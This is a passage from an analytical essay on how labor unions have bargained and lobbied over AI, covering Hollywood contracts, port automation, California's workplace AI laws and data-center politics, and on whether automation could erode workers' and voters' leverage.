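Unions already negotiated regularly with employers when generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video) began to affect their members' work. They have since won limits on AI through strikes, contracts and state laws. Most of these limits protect jobs and working conditions. Unions disagree about whether to slow the AI industry itself.

### Hollywood

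The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023, according to Rutgers University's labor school. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, joined the writers in July and struck for 118 days. AI was only one cause of the strikes, as both unions also wanted more money from streaming.

The writers' contract limited the use of AI but did not ban it. Text from an AI system does not count as a writer's work, so a studio cannot use it to cut a writer's credit or pay. Studios must also disclose when material they give writers came from AI, and they cannot force writers to use AI tools. The actors' contract dealt mainly with digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a real person's face or voice. A producer needs the actor's consent and has to describe how it will use the replica. If the actor helped to make it, the producer generally pays for the days the actor would otherwise have worked.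 The rules on "synthetic performers", which are not copies of any particular person, were weaker and only required producers to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

SAG-AFTRA's 2025 contract for commercials added to these terms. According to the union, it bars companies from training AI on performers' data without consent. An advertiser that uses a replica to generate a performance must pay 1.5 times the actor's session fee, plus the usual fees for running the commercial. The advertiser might still save money on a studio and crew, but would not save on the actor's pay.

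The 2026 film and television contracts were reached without strikes and added less on AI. Writers approved theirs by 4,282 votes to 456. Studios must now notify the guild in writing if they license writers' work to train generative AI, and the guild can ask to discuss payment, according to Screen Daily. This is much weaker than a right to be paid, and The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* calls the summary "fairly light" on AI. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that the actors' contract says producers do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value" to the film, wording that gives producers a lot of discretion. More than 90% of the actors who voted approved the deal, but only about 19% of those eligible voted,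 according to Dalton (2026), in *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*.

The writers had other priorities besides AI in 2026, so their contract doesn't by itself show that unions need a strike to get strong AI terms. In the Writers Guild of America's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement With AMPTP* (2026), Michele Mulroney, president of the guild's western branch, emphasized the shrinking industry and the rising cost of the members' health fund. Both contracts last four years instead of the usual three. The writers' contract runs until May 2030, so they may not get another good chance to strike over AI until then, however much the technology changes.

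A contract protects only the people who work under it, so the actors also sought legislation. A 2024 California law applies to contract clauses that let a digital replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person. It makes such a clause unenforceable if the clause does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union in the negotiation. As with the boiler code, private groups worked out terms first, and a law then covered people outside those groups. In 2026 California also began requiring companies to label AI-generated performers, according to *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026).

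### Docks and driverless vehicles

In October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts, went on strike for three days. Employers offered a 62% raise over six years, and the two sides left automation for later talks. The contract that members ratified in February 2025 bans fully automated equipment, which works without a human operator. Employers can still introduce semi-automated cranes, but they reportedly agreed to hire at least one dockworker for each new crane.

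The dockworkers' greater leverage probably explains much of why their strike was shorter than those against the studios. A closed port quickly hurts importers, factories and shops across the country, while a studio can keep releasing finished films for months. The dockworkers also had political support from President-elect Trump, who publicly took their side on automation in December 2024.

The Teamsters, who represent many truck and delivery drivers, cannot strike against a robotaxi company that employs no drivers, so they have asked legislators to require a human in the vehicle. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained operator in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Another bill to protect truckers from autonomous vehicles failed in 2025.

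In Massachusetts, the Teamsters backed a bill requiring driverless cars to carry a safety operator who could take over during the ride. The bill was before the legislature's transportation committee in August 2025, when The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces* described the campaign. The union argued that driverless cars threatened public safety and jobs. Tom Mari, who leads a Teamsters local there, said companies like Waymo were expanding because "they want to make trillions of dollars by eliminating jobs."

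The safety argument is the weaker of the two, at least for robotaxis. Waymo's published crash data show considerably fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have, though the company has an interest in the result. There is less evidence on heavy trucks. The Teamsters would probably want a human in the vehicle even if everyone agreed that driverless vehicles were safer.

Rob Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy group, objects that limiting AI's productivity will slow wage and economic growth. He wants unions to push for better programs for displaced workers instead. His objection is fair against rules that keep a person in a job a machine could do just as well, but much weaker against rules on firing or surveillance, which were the main subject of the fight in California.

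### California's No Robo Bosses Act

In 2025 Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 7, a bill to stop employers from relying mainly on software to discipline or fire people. According to HR Dive, he warned that hundreds of "bossware" products were on the market and that some had led to accidental dismissals. The bill would also have made employers tell workers in advance that they used such systems. The legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting in particular that the notice requirements were too broad.

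Unions responded by threatening to withhold support from Newsom. On February 4, 2026, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler appeared near the state capitol with Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California federation, and union leaders from Iowa, Nevada, Georgia and North Carolina. Several of these states vote early in presidential primaries or hope to, and most people expected Newsom to run in 2028. In Piedmont Exedra's *‘Be on the right side of history’* (2026), Gonzalez doubts that union members would be motivated to knock on doors for someone who ignored the technology taking their jobs. Bloomberg Law's *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI* (2026) reports that the visiting leaders tied their own support to the California bills.

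McNerney's new bill, SB 947, left out the advance notice requirement that Newsom had disliked. The state Senate passed it 29 to 9 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 947*, 2026), and Newsom signed it on September 30. Employers can no longer rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision with other relevant information. The benefit to workers will depend on how seriously managers take this check. Without advance notice, workers may also find it harder to learn that their employer uses such a system.

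Newsom signed three other workplace AI laws the same day, which Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) summarizes:

- SB 951 requires employers to include information about AI in the notices they already give before mass layoffs, if AI or other automation is a substantial cause.
- AB 1883 restricts surveillance that uses AI to infer workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems. A similar restriction had been part of SB 7.
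- AB 1331 generally bans technological surveillance in workplace bathrooms.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 and SB 951 because of compliance costs and possible penalties. Other new laws protect particular occupations. California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists one that prevents the state university system from replacing faculty with AI and another that requires businesses to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request.

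The unions won seven of the nine AI bills on their list, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). Both bills they lost would have protected health care workers. Merchant describes a vetoed bill that would have protected nurses who challenge unsafe uses of AI in hospitals. That bill might have done more for patients than most of the bills Newsom signed, because nurses are often well placed to notice a system's mistakes. The miners' safety committees worked on the same principle, although they could stop work as well as complain.

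It is hard to say how much the threat influenced Newsom's decision. He had vetoed a broader bill when the unions were pressing him less, so he may have signed this one because it was narrower or because the pressure was stronger. Polls also showed strong support for regulating AI. The unions may not be able to repeat the tactic, since Newsom leaves office in January 2027 and the next governor may have no presidential campaign to protect. In September the AFL-CIO said it was still too early to discuss an endorsement.

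### Data centers divide the unions

Construction unions have a large stake in the growth of AI because their members build data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, reports that private nonresidential construction spending, excluding data centers, was almost 8% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. Spending on data centers reached a record $6.5 billion in July and accounted for all of that month's growth in nonresidential construction. Data center work has let one electricians' union local in Northern Virginia take on hundreds of new apprentices.

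In March 2026, North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 unions, announced a partnership with OpenAI to train construction workers. In April, the coalition announced a labor agreement for a Michigan campus that is part of Stargate, a data center project involving OpenAI and Oracle. Construction unions have also led opposition to data center moratoriums in several states and in Washington.

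With data centers, the advantages that helped unions win safety rules work against a moratorium. A data center may mean years of steady work for an electrician, while the benefits of a moratorium are spread across many people. About seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data center in their area, and voters backed several local measures against them in November 2026. But most opponents do not belong to any group that works on the issue.

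Other unions want labor to take the opposite side. In August 2026 Don Slaiman, the political coordinator of the Virginia electricians' local, argued in the *New York Times* that the public should support data centers if it wants to keep streaming films and using chatbots. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied in the *Guardian* that unions should unite against data centers because of the technology they make possible. Turner's members include many office workers whose jobs AI might replace, so both men argued for what their members would be expected to want.

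The AFL-CIO has to keep both kinds of union as members, and Mills Rodrigo describes its leaders as reluctant to join the opposition to data centers. They have campaigned instead for workplace rules, which are an easier compromise because electricians lose nothing when, for example, an office manager has to check a computer's advice before firing someone.

The same reasoning might apply to safety rules for AI models. Requiring a company to test a model before release would not directly harm construction workers, so the building trades might not object. They would have more reason to object to a long pause in training larger models if it led companies to cancel data centers.

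The disagreement also exists inside unions. Arria (2026) reports in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* that some leaders who have embraced AI face opposition from their own members. The miners' leaders had a similar problem in 1969, when their members went on strike without them.

### The teachers' union

The American Federation of Teachers has cooperated with AI companies more closely than most unions, and its president has also made the strongest demand for AI safety. In 2025 the union started the National Academy for AI Instruction with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, a $23 million project to train teachers to use AI. In September 2026 the union, its New York affiliate and Microsoft announced a standard for AI in schools. *AFT, UFT and Microsoft Announce 'National AI Safety & Privacy Standard'* (2026) describes the standard's protections as legally enforceable. To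 meet the standard, companies must make binding commitments on student data, safety and accountability, and have them independently certified.

That same month, the union's president, Randi Weingarten, wrote that warnings of rogue AI agents wiping out humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction", as quoted in VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*. On December 1, in *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, Weingarten (2026) called for an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, until enforceable, independently verified safeguards exist. She also wants a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities in ways that could outpace human oversight.

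Taking money from AI companies is compatible with asking governments to stop those companies' most ambitious work, though critics may find it odd. A teacher can use today's chatbots and still want a pause on more dangerous systems. The partnership raises a question about the union's independence, but it evidently did not prevent Weingarten from making the demand.

Weingarten's union has much less leverage over frontier AI than over AI in schools. Companies want access to classrooms, and that access is valuable partly because teachers cooperate, but companies can train a new model without teachers' consent. To win a pause, the union would have to rely on its votes, money and public standing. It has 1.875 million members, but Weingarten has not said what they would do to a politician who refused to support one. She does not support a national moratorium on data center construction, although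 she appeared at the event where Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill for one.

The union also has a financial interest in the industry. In the American Federation of Teachers' *AFT Demands Financial Regulators Investigate AI Bubble Risks to Workers’ Retirement Security* (2026), Weingarten asks the Treasury Secretary to investigate the debt behind AI's expansion because a collapse could damage members' pensions. This gives the union a reason to want careful financial regulation, but members could also lose money if AI companies do badly.

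### How often unions ask for safety from AI itself

The table sorts 16 of the demands described so far, or closely related ones, by whom they would mainly protect. Several could go in more than one row.

| Main concern | Demands |
|---|---|
| Jobs and pay (7) | Writers' AI terms; actors' AI terms; dockworkers' limits on automation; notice of AI layoffs; human university faculty; human school staff; human customer service |
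| Working conditions (4) | Human checks on firing; limits on emotion surveillance; no surveillance in bathrooms; 45 days' notice to public employees' unions before their employers adopt AI (vetoed) |
| Safety of patients, pupils or road users (4) | Human operators in vehicles; health professionals as final decision-makers; protection for nurses who challenge AI (vetoed); the school AI standard |
| Danger of AI to everyone (1) | Weingarten's pause on dangerous frontier AI |

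These are prominent examples, not a random sample, so the proportions are only a rough guide. Unions have also supported frontier AI bills that others proposed. SAG-AFTRA, for instance, backed a California bill on catastrophic risks that Newsom vetoed in 2024. But unions rarely put such risks at the center of their own campaigns.

Unions sometimes use the language of AI safety to describe threats to workers. In AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI*, the "existential risks" are risks to workers' livelihoods and rights, and the "safety" measures include the bill on automated firing. A broader coalition has similar priorities. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins 40 Groups Calling on Congress to Center Workers* (2026), about a letter 40 groups sent to Congress that April, highlights civil rights, workplace surveillance and better data on the labor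 market.

Unions have good reason to put jobs first. A writer whose script is used to train an AI model suffers a personal loss, and the guild exists to deal with such complaints. An AI catastrophe would harm writers no more than anyone else, so they have an incentive to leave the work of preventing one to others. The miners' campaign was different because the miners had the most leverage and were also the ones breathing the dust.

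Some of these demands could still make AI safer for the public. Nurses who insist on making the final decision protect their own authority, much as steamboat engineers did when they asked for licensing, but they may also catch errors that would hurt patients. It is less clear how a rule about customer service or film extras would reduce the danger from an AI system that could help someone make a biological weapon.

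### Strengthening unions as AI policy

Some of labor's allies want the government to give workers more power to bargain over AI, instead of writing every protection into law. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups on November 30, 2026, argues that workers can best see how AI affects their jobs. Unions have already negotiated limits on surveillance and protections against losing work to AI. The institute therefore recommends legislation such as the PRO Act, which would make forming a union easier and penalize employers who illegally obstruct one. The House passed versions of the PRO Act in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate passed neither.

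Unions and employers can adapt negotiated rules to a particular workplace, and a union is there every day to notice violations, which seems to have mattered in the mines. But few American employees belong to a union, and passing the PRO Act would probably require some of the political strength it is meant to create. Stronger unions would also pursue what their own members want. The writers might get better terms on AI training, and the building trades would be better able to defend data centers.

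## Whether AI reduces workers' leverage

Bargaining rights help most when an employer cannot manage without its workers. The miners who struck over black lung could shut the coalfields because nobody else could run the mines. If AI can do the work that strikers refuse to do, strikes will cost employers less, and workers will lose some of the leverage that Piven describes. Some researchers think governments could stop needing people too, which would weaken almost every constituency, not just unions.

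### The argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out this argument in detail. They describe people slowly losing control of the economy, culture and government without any AI system rebelling or seizing power. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies and governments now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
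2. People keep these institutions in line partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly just by being needed. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and skilled work has a reason to educate them and keep them fairly content.
3. If AI replaces human labor and thinking, both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward something harmful, AI systems may pursue it more effectively than people do.
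5. The damage can spread. Companies that grow rich from AI, for instance, can use the money to influence laws.
6. If this goes far enough, people could lose any real say over their future, and perhaps even the means to feed themselves.

The second step matters most for safety rules, but it is hard to test because no modern society has been able to do without most of its people. Kulveit and colleagues rely partly on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they needed their citizens' work, taxes and military service. This is a plausible account of how people won political rights, but it doesn't settle whether they would lose those rights if that need disappeared.

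Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed the process, competition would discourage them from stopping it, since a company or country that kept people in charge would fall behind one that did not. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) uses an economic model to give another reason. A worker who loses a job spends less, and most of the lost sales fall on other firms. Suppose there are ten similar firms and each automated job removes $100 of spending. The firm that cuts the job bears only $10 of the loss and ignores the other $90, so the ten firms automate more than is good for them as a group.

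Bargaining over severance pay can reduce this problem. In the model, the ignored loss is (1 − 1/N)(ℓ − λσ), where N is the number of firms, ℓ is the spending lost with each job, σ is severance pay and λ is the share of it that workers spend. With 10 firms and $100 of spending lost per job, severance that restores $60 of spending cuts the ignored loss from $90 to $36. The ignored loss reaches zero only if severance replaces all the lost spending, which few unions could win. The firms cannot easily solve the problem by agreeing to automate less, because each would gain by breaking the agreement.

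A government could instead tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people living on these payments would still have little leverage, because they would depend on the government more than it depended on them.

### The comparison with oil states

The essay series *The Intelligence Curse* compares AI to oil. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil. Such a government needs few taxpayers, so it has less reason to build schools or listen to the public. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might behave the same way. It might behave worse, since an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, and its oil will eventually run out.

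Oil states vary widely, however. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI use, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is false of Saudi Arabia and Oman.

Oman is a good counterexample to the idea that people can't have leverage over a government that hardly needs their work. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the comparable figure fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers provide welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. Defenders of the comparison between AI and oil answer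 that AI surveillance and armed drones could make revolts much easier to suppress.

Norway is the other well-known exception. It was a stable democracy with a capable civil service long before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. One critic of *The Intelligence Curse* rejects both the usual account of the resource curse and the essays' contrast between Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The contrast is indeed a poor test, because Congo's history of conflict and bad government could explain its poverty even if its minerals played no part. But Norway's example doesn't show that democracy would survive near-full automation, because oil supplies only about 30% of its government's revenue and Norwegians still do the country's work.

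### What a strike costs an employer

The effect on strikes is easier to work out. Suppose a firm adds $1 million of value a day (its sales minus the cost of the materials and services it buys). It pays $400,000 of this to 1,000 workers, which leaves $600,000. If they all strike, the firm saves their wages but loses whatever value AI cannot produce without them.

| Share of output AI keeps going | Value added per day | Wages paid | Left for the firm | Change from a normal day |
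|---|---|---|---|---|
| No strike | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 | None |
| 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 | −$600,000 |
| 20% | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 | −$400,000 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $0 | $600,000 | None |
| 70% | $700,000 | $0 | $700,000 | +$100,000 |

The break-even point is 60% because wages are 40% of value added. Above it, only the strikers lose money, and they lose $400,000 a day however much the AI can do. These figures leave out the cost of running the AI and the loss of customers who never return, both of which would raise the break-even point.

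A firm at 70% would have little reason to employ these workers even if they never went on strike. Losing leverage and losing the job are therefore closely connected. Most workers who still have jobs are probably below the break-even point and still have some leverage, though less than before.

AI can also increase workers' leverage. An AI system that can do 70% of a firm's tasks may not be able to maintain 70% of its output during a strike. If a product needs ten steps and AI can do nine of them, nothing ships until somebody does the tenth. Suppose the firm automates most of its work and keeps 250 of its 1,000 workers, still at $400 a day each, for tasks that everything else depends on. If they strike, the firm saves $100,000 a day in wages but loses $1 million in output, a net loss of $900,000 a day. Before AI, a strike by all 1,000 workers cost it $600,000 a day.

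Each striker now costs the firm $3,600 a day instead of $600. The strikers can also hold out longer, because a $4 million strike fund that could replace the wages of 1,000 workers for ten days could support the remaining 250 for 40 days.

Workers who are a bottleneck can still lose. In 1981 President Reagan fired more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers and kept planes flying with supervisors, military controllers and staff who had not joined the strike. A firm that depends on 250 people has a strong reason to automate their tasks next. The 750 who have already left get nothing from the bargain unless the remaining 250 choose to help them.

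Most workers, like the teachers, could never put much pressure on an AI developer by striking, so they have little of that leverage to lose. Engineers at AI companies are an exception. If automation weakens the unions' role in safety policy, it will probably do so mainly by reducing the members, money and votes they can use to influence legislators.

### What robots did to unions

The best evidence on automation and union membership comes from research on industrial robots. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 western European countries between 2002 and 2018. Most of these countries publish only a national figure for union density, the share of employees who belong to a union. The researchers therefore used survey answers to estimate how likely different kinds of workers were to be members, then worked out the density in each region and industry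 from census data.

Union density fell more in regions that were more exposed to robots. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure reduced density by about a third of a standard deviation. But Agnolin and colleagues found no clear evidence that density fell within the industries that adopted the most robots. Instead, jobs moved from industries with strong unions, such as car manufacturing, to services where unions were weaker. This suggests that robots did not make workers give up on unions in general, though the remaining factory workers may still have lost leverage, since a union can keep its members and still win less for them.

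AI threatens a different set of jobs. According to official figures, only a few percent of Americans in computing, finance and sales belong to a union, although about a third of those in teaching and library work do. AI could therefore raise union density while reducing membership. For example, if 400 of 1,000 workers are in offices where 5% are union members, and the other 600 work elsewhere, where 13% are, there are 98 members, or 9.8%. If 100 of the office jobs disappear and membership rates stay the same, there are 93 members among 900 workers, or 10.3%. Density rises even though the unions lose five members and another 95 people lose their jobs.

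The effect on workers' leverage also depends on where displaced workers go. Agnolin and colleagues cite research showing that competition from Chinese imports slightly reduced union membership in American manufacturing but increased it in sectors such as health care and education. In *Workforce in motion*, a forecast from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect much of the growth in better-paid jobs to come in management and in health care and construction, where unions have a real presence.

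Some evidence also links robots to weaker political influence for unions. Balcazar's *Unions and robots* connects robots to weaker American unions and to changes in policy. Agnolin and colleagues summarize it as finding that members of Congress from districts with more robots were less responsive to unions' interests, particularly on help for people hurt by foreign competition. They also cite research that found that unions under pressure spend more on recruiting and keeping members, which leaves less for politics. Losing political influence could affect safety rules that nobody would strike for, since unions got most of what they wanted from OSHA's founding law by lobbying, not by stopping production.

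A fall in labor's share of income is another possible sign of declining leverage. Kulveit and colleagues say the share has stayed at about 60% of US output for over a century. Other measures look less stable, and the official one for American businesses fell by several percentage points after 2000. The sociologist Tali Kristal attributes part of the decline in labor's share to computers, which weakened unions as well as replacing workers. These changes came before generative AI, so they are weak evidence about AI's effect. A falling share also doesn't always mean that workers have less leverage. In the example above, wages fell from 40% of value added to 10%, but the remaining workers could do more damage by striking.

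European workers also have sources of influence that depend less on stopping production. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Scandinavian unions worked with researchers in the 1970s to influence how employers introduced computers. A 2021 Spanish law gives employee representatives the right to know the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites a survey in which 20% of European service-sector unions had a collective agreement covering AI and another 42% were in talks or negotiations. Employers must respect a legal right to information even if they could easily survive a strike. But a legislature can repeal that right, and workers may need other leverage to prevent this.

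### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two groups that study the labor market, estimated that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million predicted by the pre-pandemic trend from 2005 to 2019 (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 missing jobs are ones employers would have added if the trend had continued.

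The researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole gap. Companies hired too many people during the pandemic, and higher interest rates then made expansion more expensive. The timing also counts against AI as the original cause. According to the Burning Glass Institute's *1 big thing* (2026), the main white-collar industries have been losing jobs since late 2022, when ChatGPT had just come out and few companies could have reorganized around it. AI may still have prolonged or deepened the decline.

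*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides better evidence that AI is involved. It uses payroll records through September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The estimate controls for shocks that affect a whole firm, so a company that cut hiring equally in all occupations because of interest rates would not produce this pattern. The losses were also concentrated in occupations where AI tends to replace people's work rather than assist it. Still, young workers in these occupations might have done badly for other reasons, such as a trend toward hiring only experienced programmers.

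Employers give a more positive account. The Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,500 executives and senior hiring managers. Among employers that had at least explored using AI, 46% said they increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13% said they reduced it. But the payroll data deserve more weight, because the survey counted employers rather than jobs, and one bank that cancels its graduate program can cut more jobs than dozens of small firms add by hiring one more person each.

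Even if AI is responsible for many of the missing jobs, the losses are diffuse, like the benefits of a safety rule, and have not created an obvious constituency. "The missing workers aren't being laid off," the Burning Glass and RAISE US researchers wrote. A factory closure leaves hundreds of people in one town with the same grievance and often the same union. A graduate who sends out 200 applications and hears nothing has no former colleagues to organize with, and may never learn whether AI was the reason.

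Slower hiring can also weaken workers who still have jobs, because they are less likely to risk a fight with the boss if they cannot easily find another job. Irwin and Brown quote Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, who wants the government to use some of the gains from AI to create jobs in areas such as caregiving and education. He argues that workers can demand better wages and conditions when they have several offers. On this view, cash payments to people without jobs would not protect workers' leverage the way full employment does.

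### Votes do not depend on jobs

People who lose their jobs can still vote. Retired Americans cannot strike, but they vote in large numbers, and few politicians dare to cut their pensions. Women's groups campaigned for the 1938 food and drug law without threatening to stop production. If votes and organization can win and protect a safety rule, losing the power to strike may not matter so much.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) dismisses this hope. It argues that fair elections have always coexisted with great inequalities of power, and that it is "simply delusional" to expect today's democratic institutions to control big technology companies and the AI they are building. The first point is right, but the second is too strong. Car manufacturing was one of America's richest industries in 1966, when Congress regulated it without a single vote against the final bill.

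In a more careful reply, Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less. Politicians might rely on AI for advice and for drafting laws, and voters might find the results too complex to judge. A government that needed people less would also lose less by taking away their rights. The example of retirees may not be reassuring, since workers still produce the wealth that pays for retirees' pensions. Nobody knows how politicians would treat an electorate made up almost entirely of people who, like retirees, don't work.

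Threatened workers may also become more active before they lose their leverage. Hollywood's writers struck over AI in 2023, when studios still could not do without them. Many occupations may have a period when workers can see the threat clearly but employers still need them. This is probably workers' best chance to win lasting rules, but it could be short, and those who wait for proof that AI can replace them may miss it.

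Professionals might be especially effective politically if AI threatened them. Lawyers, managers and programmers tend to vote and donate, and to know how to deal with officials. But there seems to be little research yet on how such people act politically after losing work to AI, and unemployment often makes people less likely to vote. So far the clearest losses are among people in their early twenties, who vote less than older people and have had little time to build professional networks. Payroll evidence suggests that experienced professionals, who have more political resources, have been less affected.

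### What politicians say about AI and work

If threatened workers were already mobilizing effectively, parliamentary speeches might reflect it. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. They used a language model to find speeches about AI and work and to classify the responses politicians proposed.

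| Response | Share of mentions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | Support for firms, infrastructure |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Worker voice, limits on surveillance, robot taxes |
| Training | 20.6% | Retraining, AI literacy |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, basic income |

Even in 2026, AI and work came up in less than 1% of speeches. When politicians did discuss it, they mostly wanted to speed up adoption. They seldom talked about compensating people who lose out, which surprised the researchers because earlier work on automation had assumed that politics would be mainly about helping those people. This may only be because few people have visibly lost out so far.

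The radical left was the clearest supporter of restrictions. Greens were evenly divided between restriction and enablement, and social democrats leaned toward enablement even though they saw AI as a threat about as often as an opportunity. The radical right joined the mainstream right in favoring adoption. Yet several studies have found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to support the radical right. Such workers may be angry and politically active without electing anyone who wants to restrict AI.

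Agnolin and colleagues suggest that the decline of unions helps explain this pattern. Unions once encouraged members to see lost jobs as an economic conflict with employers, and connected them to parties that favored redistribution. Without a union, a displaced worker may be more open to a politician who blames immigrants. Threats to jobs can therefore mobilize people without building support for technology rules.

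However, speeches are only a rough guide to power. The study did not measure laws or lobbying, and politicians may talk about investment while quietly accepting a union's amendment. Government parties also favored adoption more than opposition parties did, so a change of government could shift the balance even if public opinion stayed the same.

### What people learn at work

AI could also affect voters by changing what they know. *The Division of Understanding* (Bonomi, 2026) presents a model in which people learn things at work that help them judge public policies. For example, a customs specialist at a port understands inspections, and a terminal operator understands loading. A coordinator has to understand how both fit with inland transport, so they are better placed to judge a plan to expand the port.

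The model measures the breadth of a job as 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of knowledge the job takes from each field. A job that uses only one field scores 1 − 1² = 0. A coordinator's job that relies equally on three fields scores 1 − 3 × (1/3)² = 2/3. The score is the chance that two randomly picked pieces of the required knowledge come from different fields.

Voters who understand an issue are better at telling good policies from bad ones, so candidates put more effort into policy to win their votes. But employers pay workers for what their knowledge adds to production, not for this benefit to elections, so firms may divide work more narrowly than is good for democracy.

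In this model, the effect of AI depends on which workers it replaces. If it replaces specialists, a larger share of the remaining workers are coordinators, so voters understand complex issues better. If it replaces coordinators, the remaining jobs are narrower and voters' understanding declines. Firms may automate coordination for a small gain in productivity even when automating specialist work would leave society better off.

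This is relevant to AI safety rules, which require voters to think about technology, economics and national security together. The evidence for the model is still thin. In a Dutch survey, workers answered questions about family policy more accurately when their occupational knowledge matched the subject. In a European Central Bank survey, people with supervisory or strategic duties knew more about inflation and the bank's role. Bonomi acknowledges that these patterns don't prove that the jobs caused the knowledge, and better-informed people may be more likely to become supervisors. Bonomi also assumes that AI capacity is limited and people still work, so the model doesn't cover a world in which AI does nearly everything.

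### If AI could do nearly everything

Most forecasts for the next decade predict much less disruption than that. Jassem (2026), in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, describes three levels of disruption outlined by Anthropic, with that loss possible within four years. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that about 11 million American workers (range 6 million to 16 million) in declining occupations may need to move to new ones. They also think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces. Either outcome would be a large upheaval, but employers would still need most workers and governments could still tax them. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied only 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

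The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* is much stronger for a world where AI can do almost any job, including those of police officers and soldiers. Rulers have to consider that security forces might refuse to fire on crowds, as they sometimes have, but a government with automated forces would not have to. People might still live comfortably in such a world, an outcome Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and many people struggle to meet their basic needs.

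High wages and successful strikes may be weak evidence that workers' leverage will last. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, because the remaining human work becomes more valuable, and then collapse shortly before automation is complete. The power to strike could follow the same pattern. The last workers at a bottleneck might have more leverage than any union today, until an AI system could do their job too.

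## Professional bodies and AI company staff

AI engineers could hurt a developer by striking, but professions seldom influence safety that way. American cities generally will not issue a permit for a large building until a licensed engineer or architect has stamped the plans. An engineer who thinks a design is unsafe can refuse to stamp it, and the owner cannot hire someone without a license to do it instead.

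An engineer's refusal to stamp a dangerous design works because engineers know things the owner does not, the law reserves the job for license holders, and a state board can take away the license of anyone who stamps one. Engineers' societies also write many of the standards a building has to meet, as they did for boilers.

AI engineers have scarce knowledge but hardly any legal power. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society for computer scientists, has a code of ethics, but a programmer who breaks it can lose only their membership, which employers do not require. The national council of state engineering boards began offering a license exam in software engineering in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after 81 people had taken it. Programmers did not need the license to get work. The professions with the most legal power over AI are mostly those whose work AI might replace.

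### Therapists and nurses

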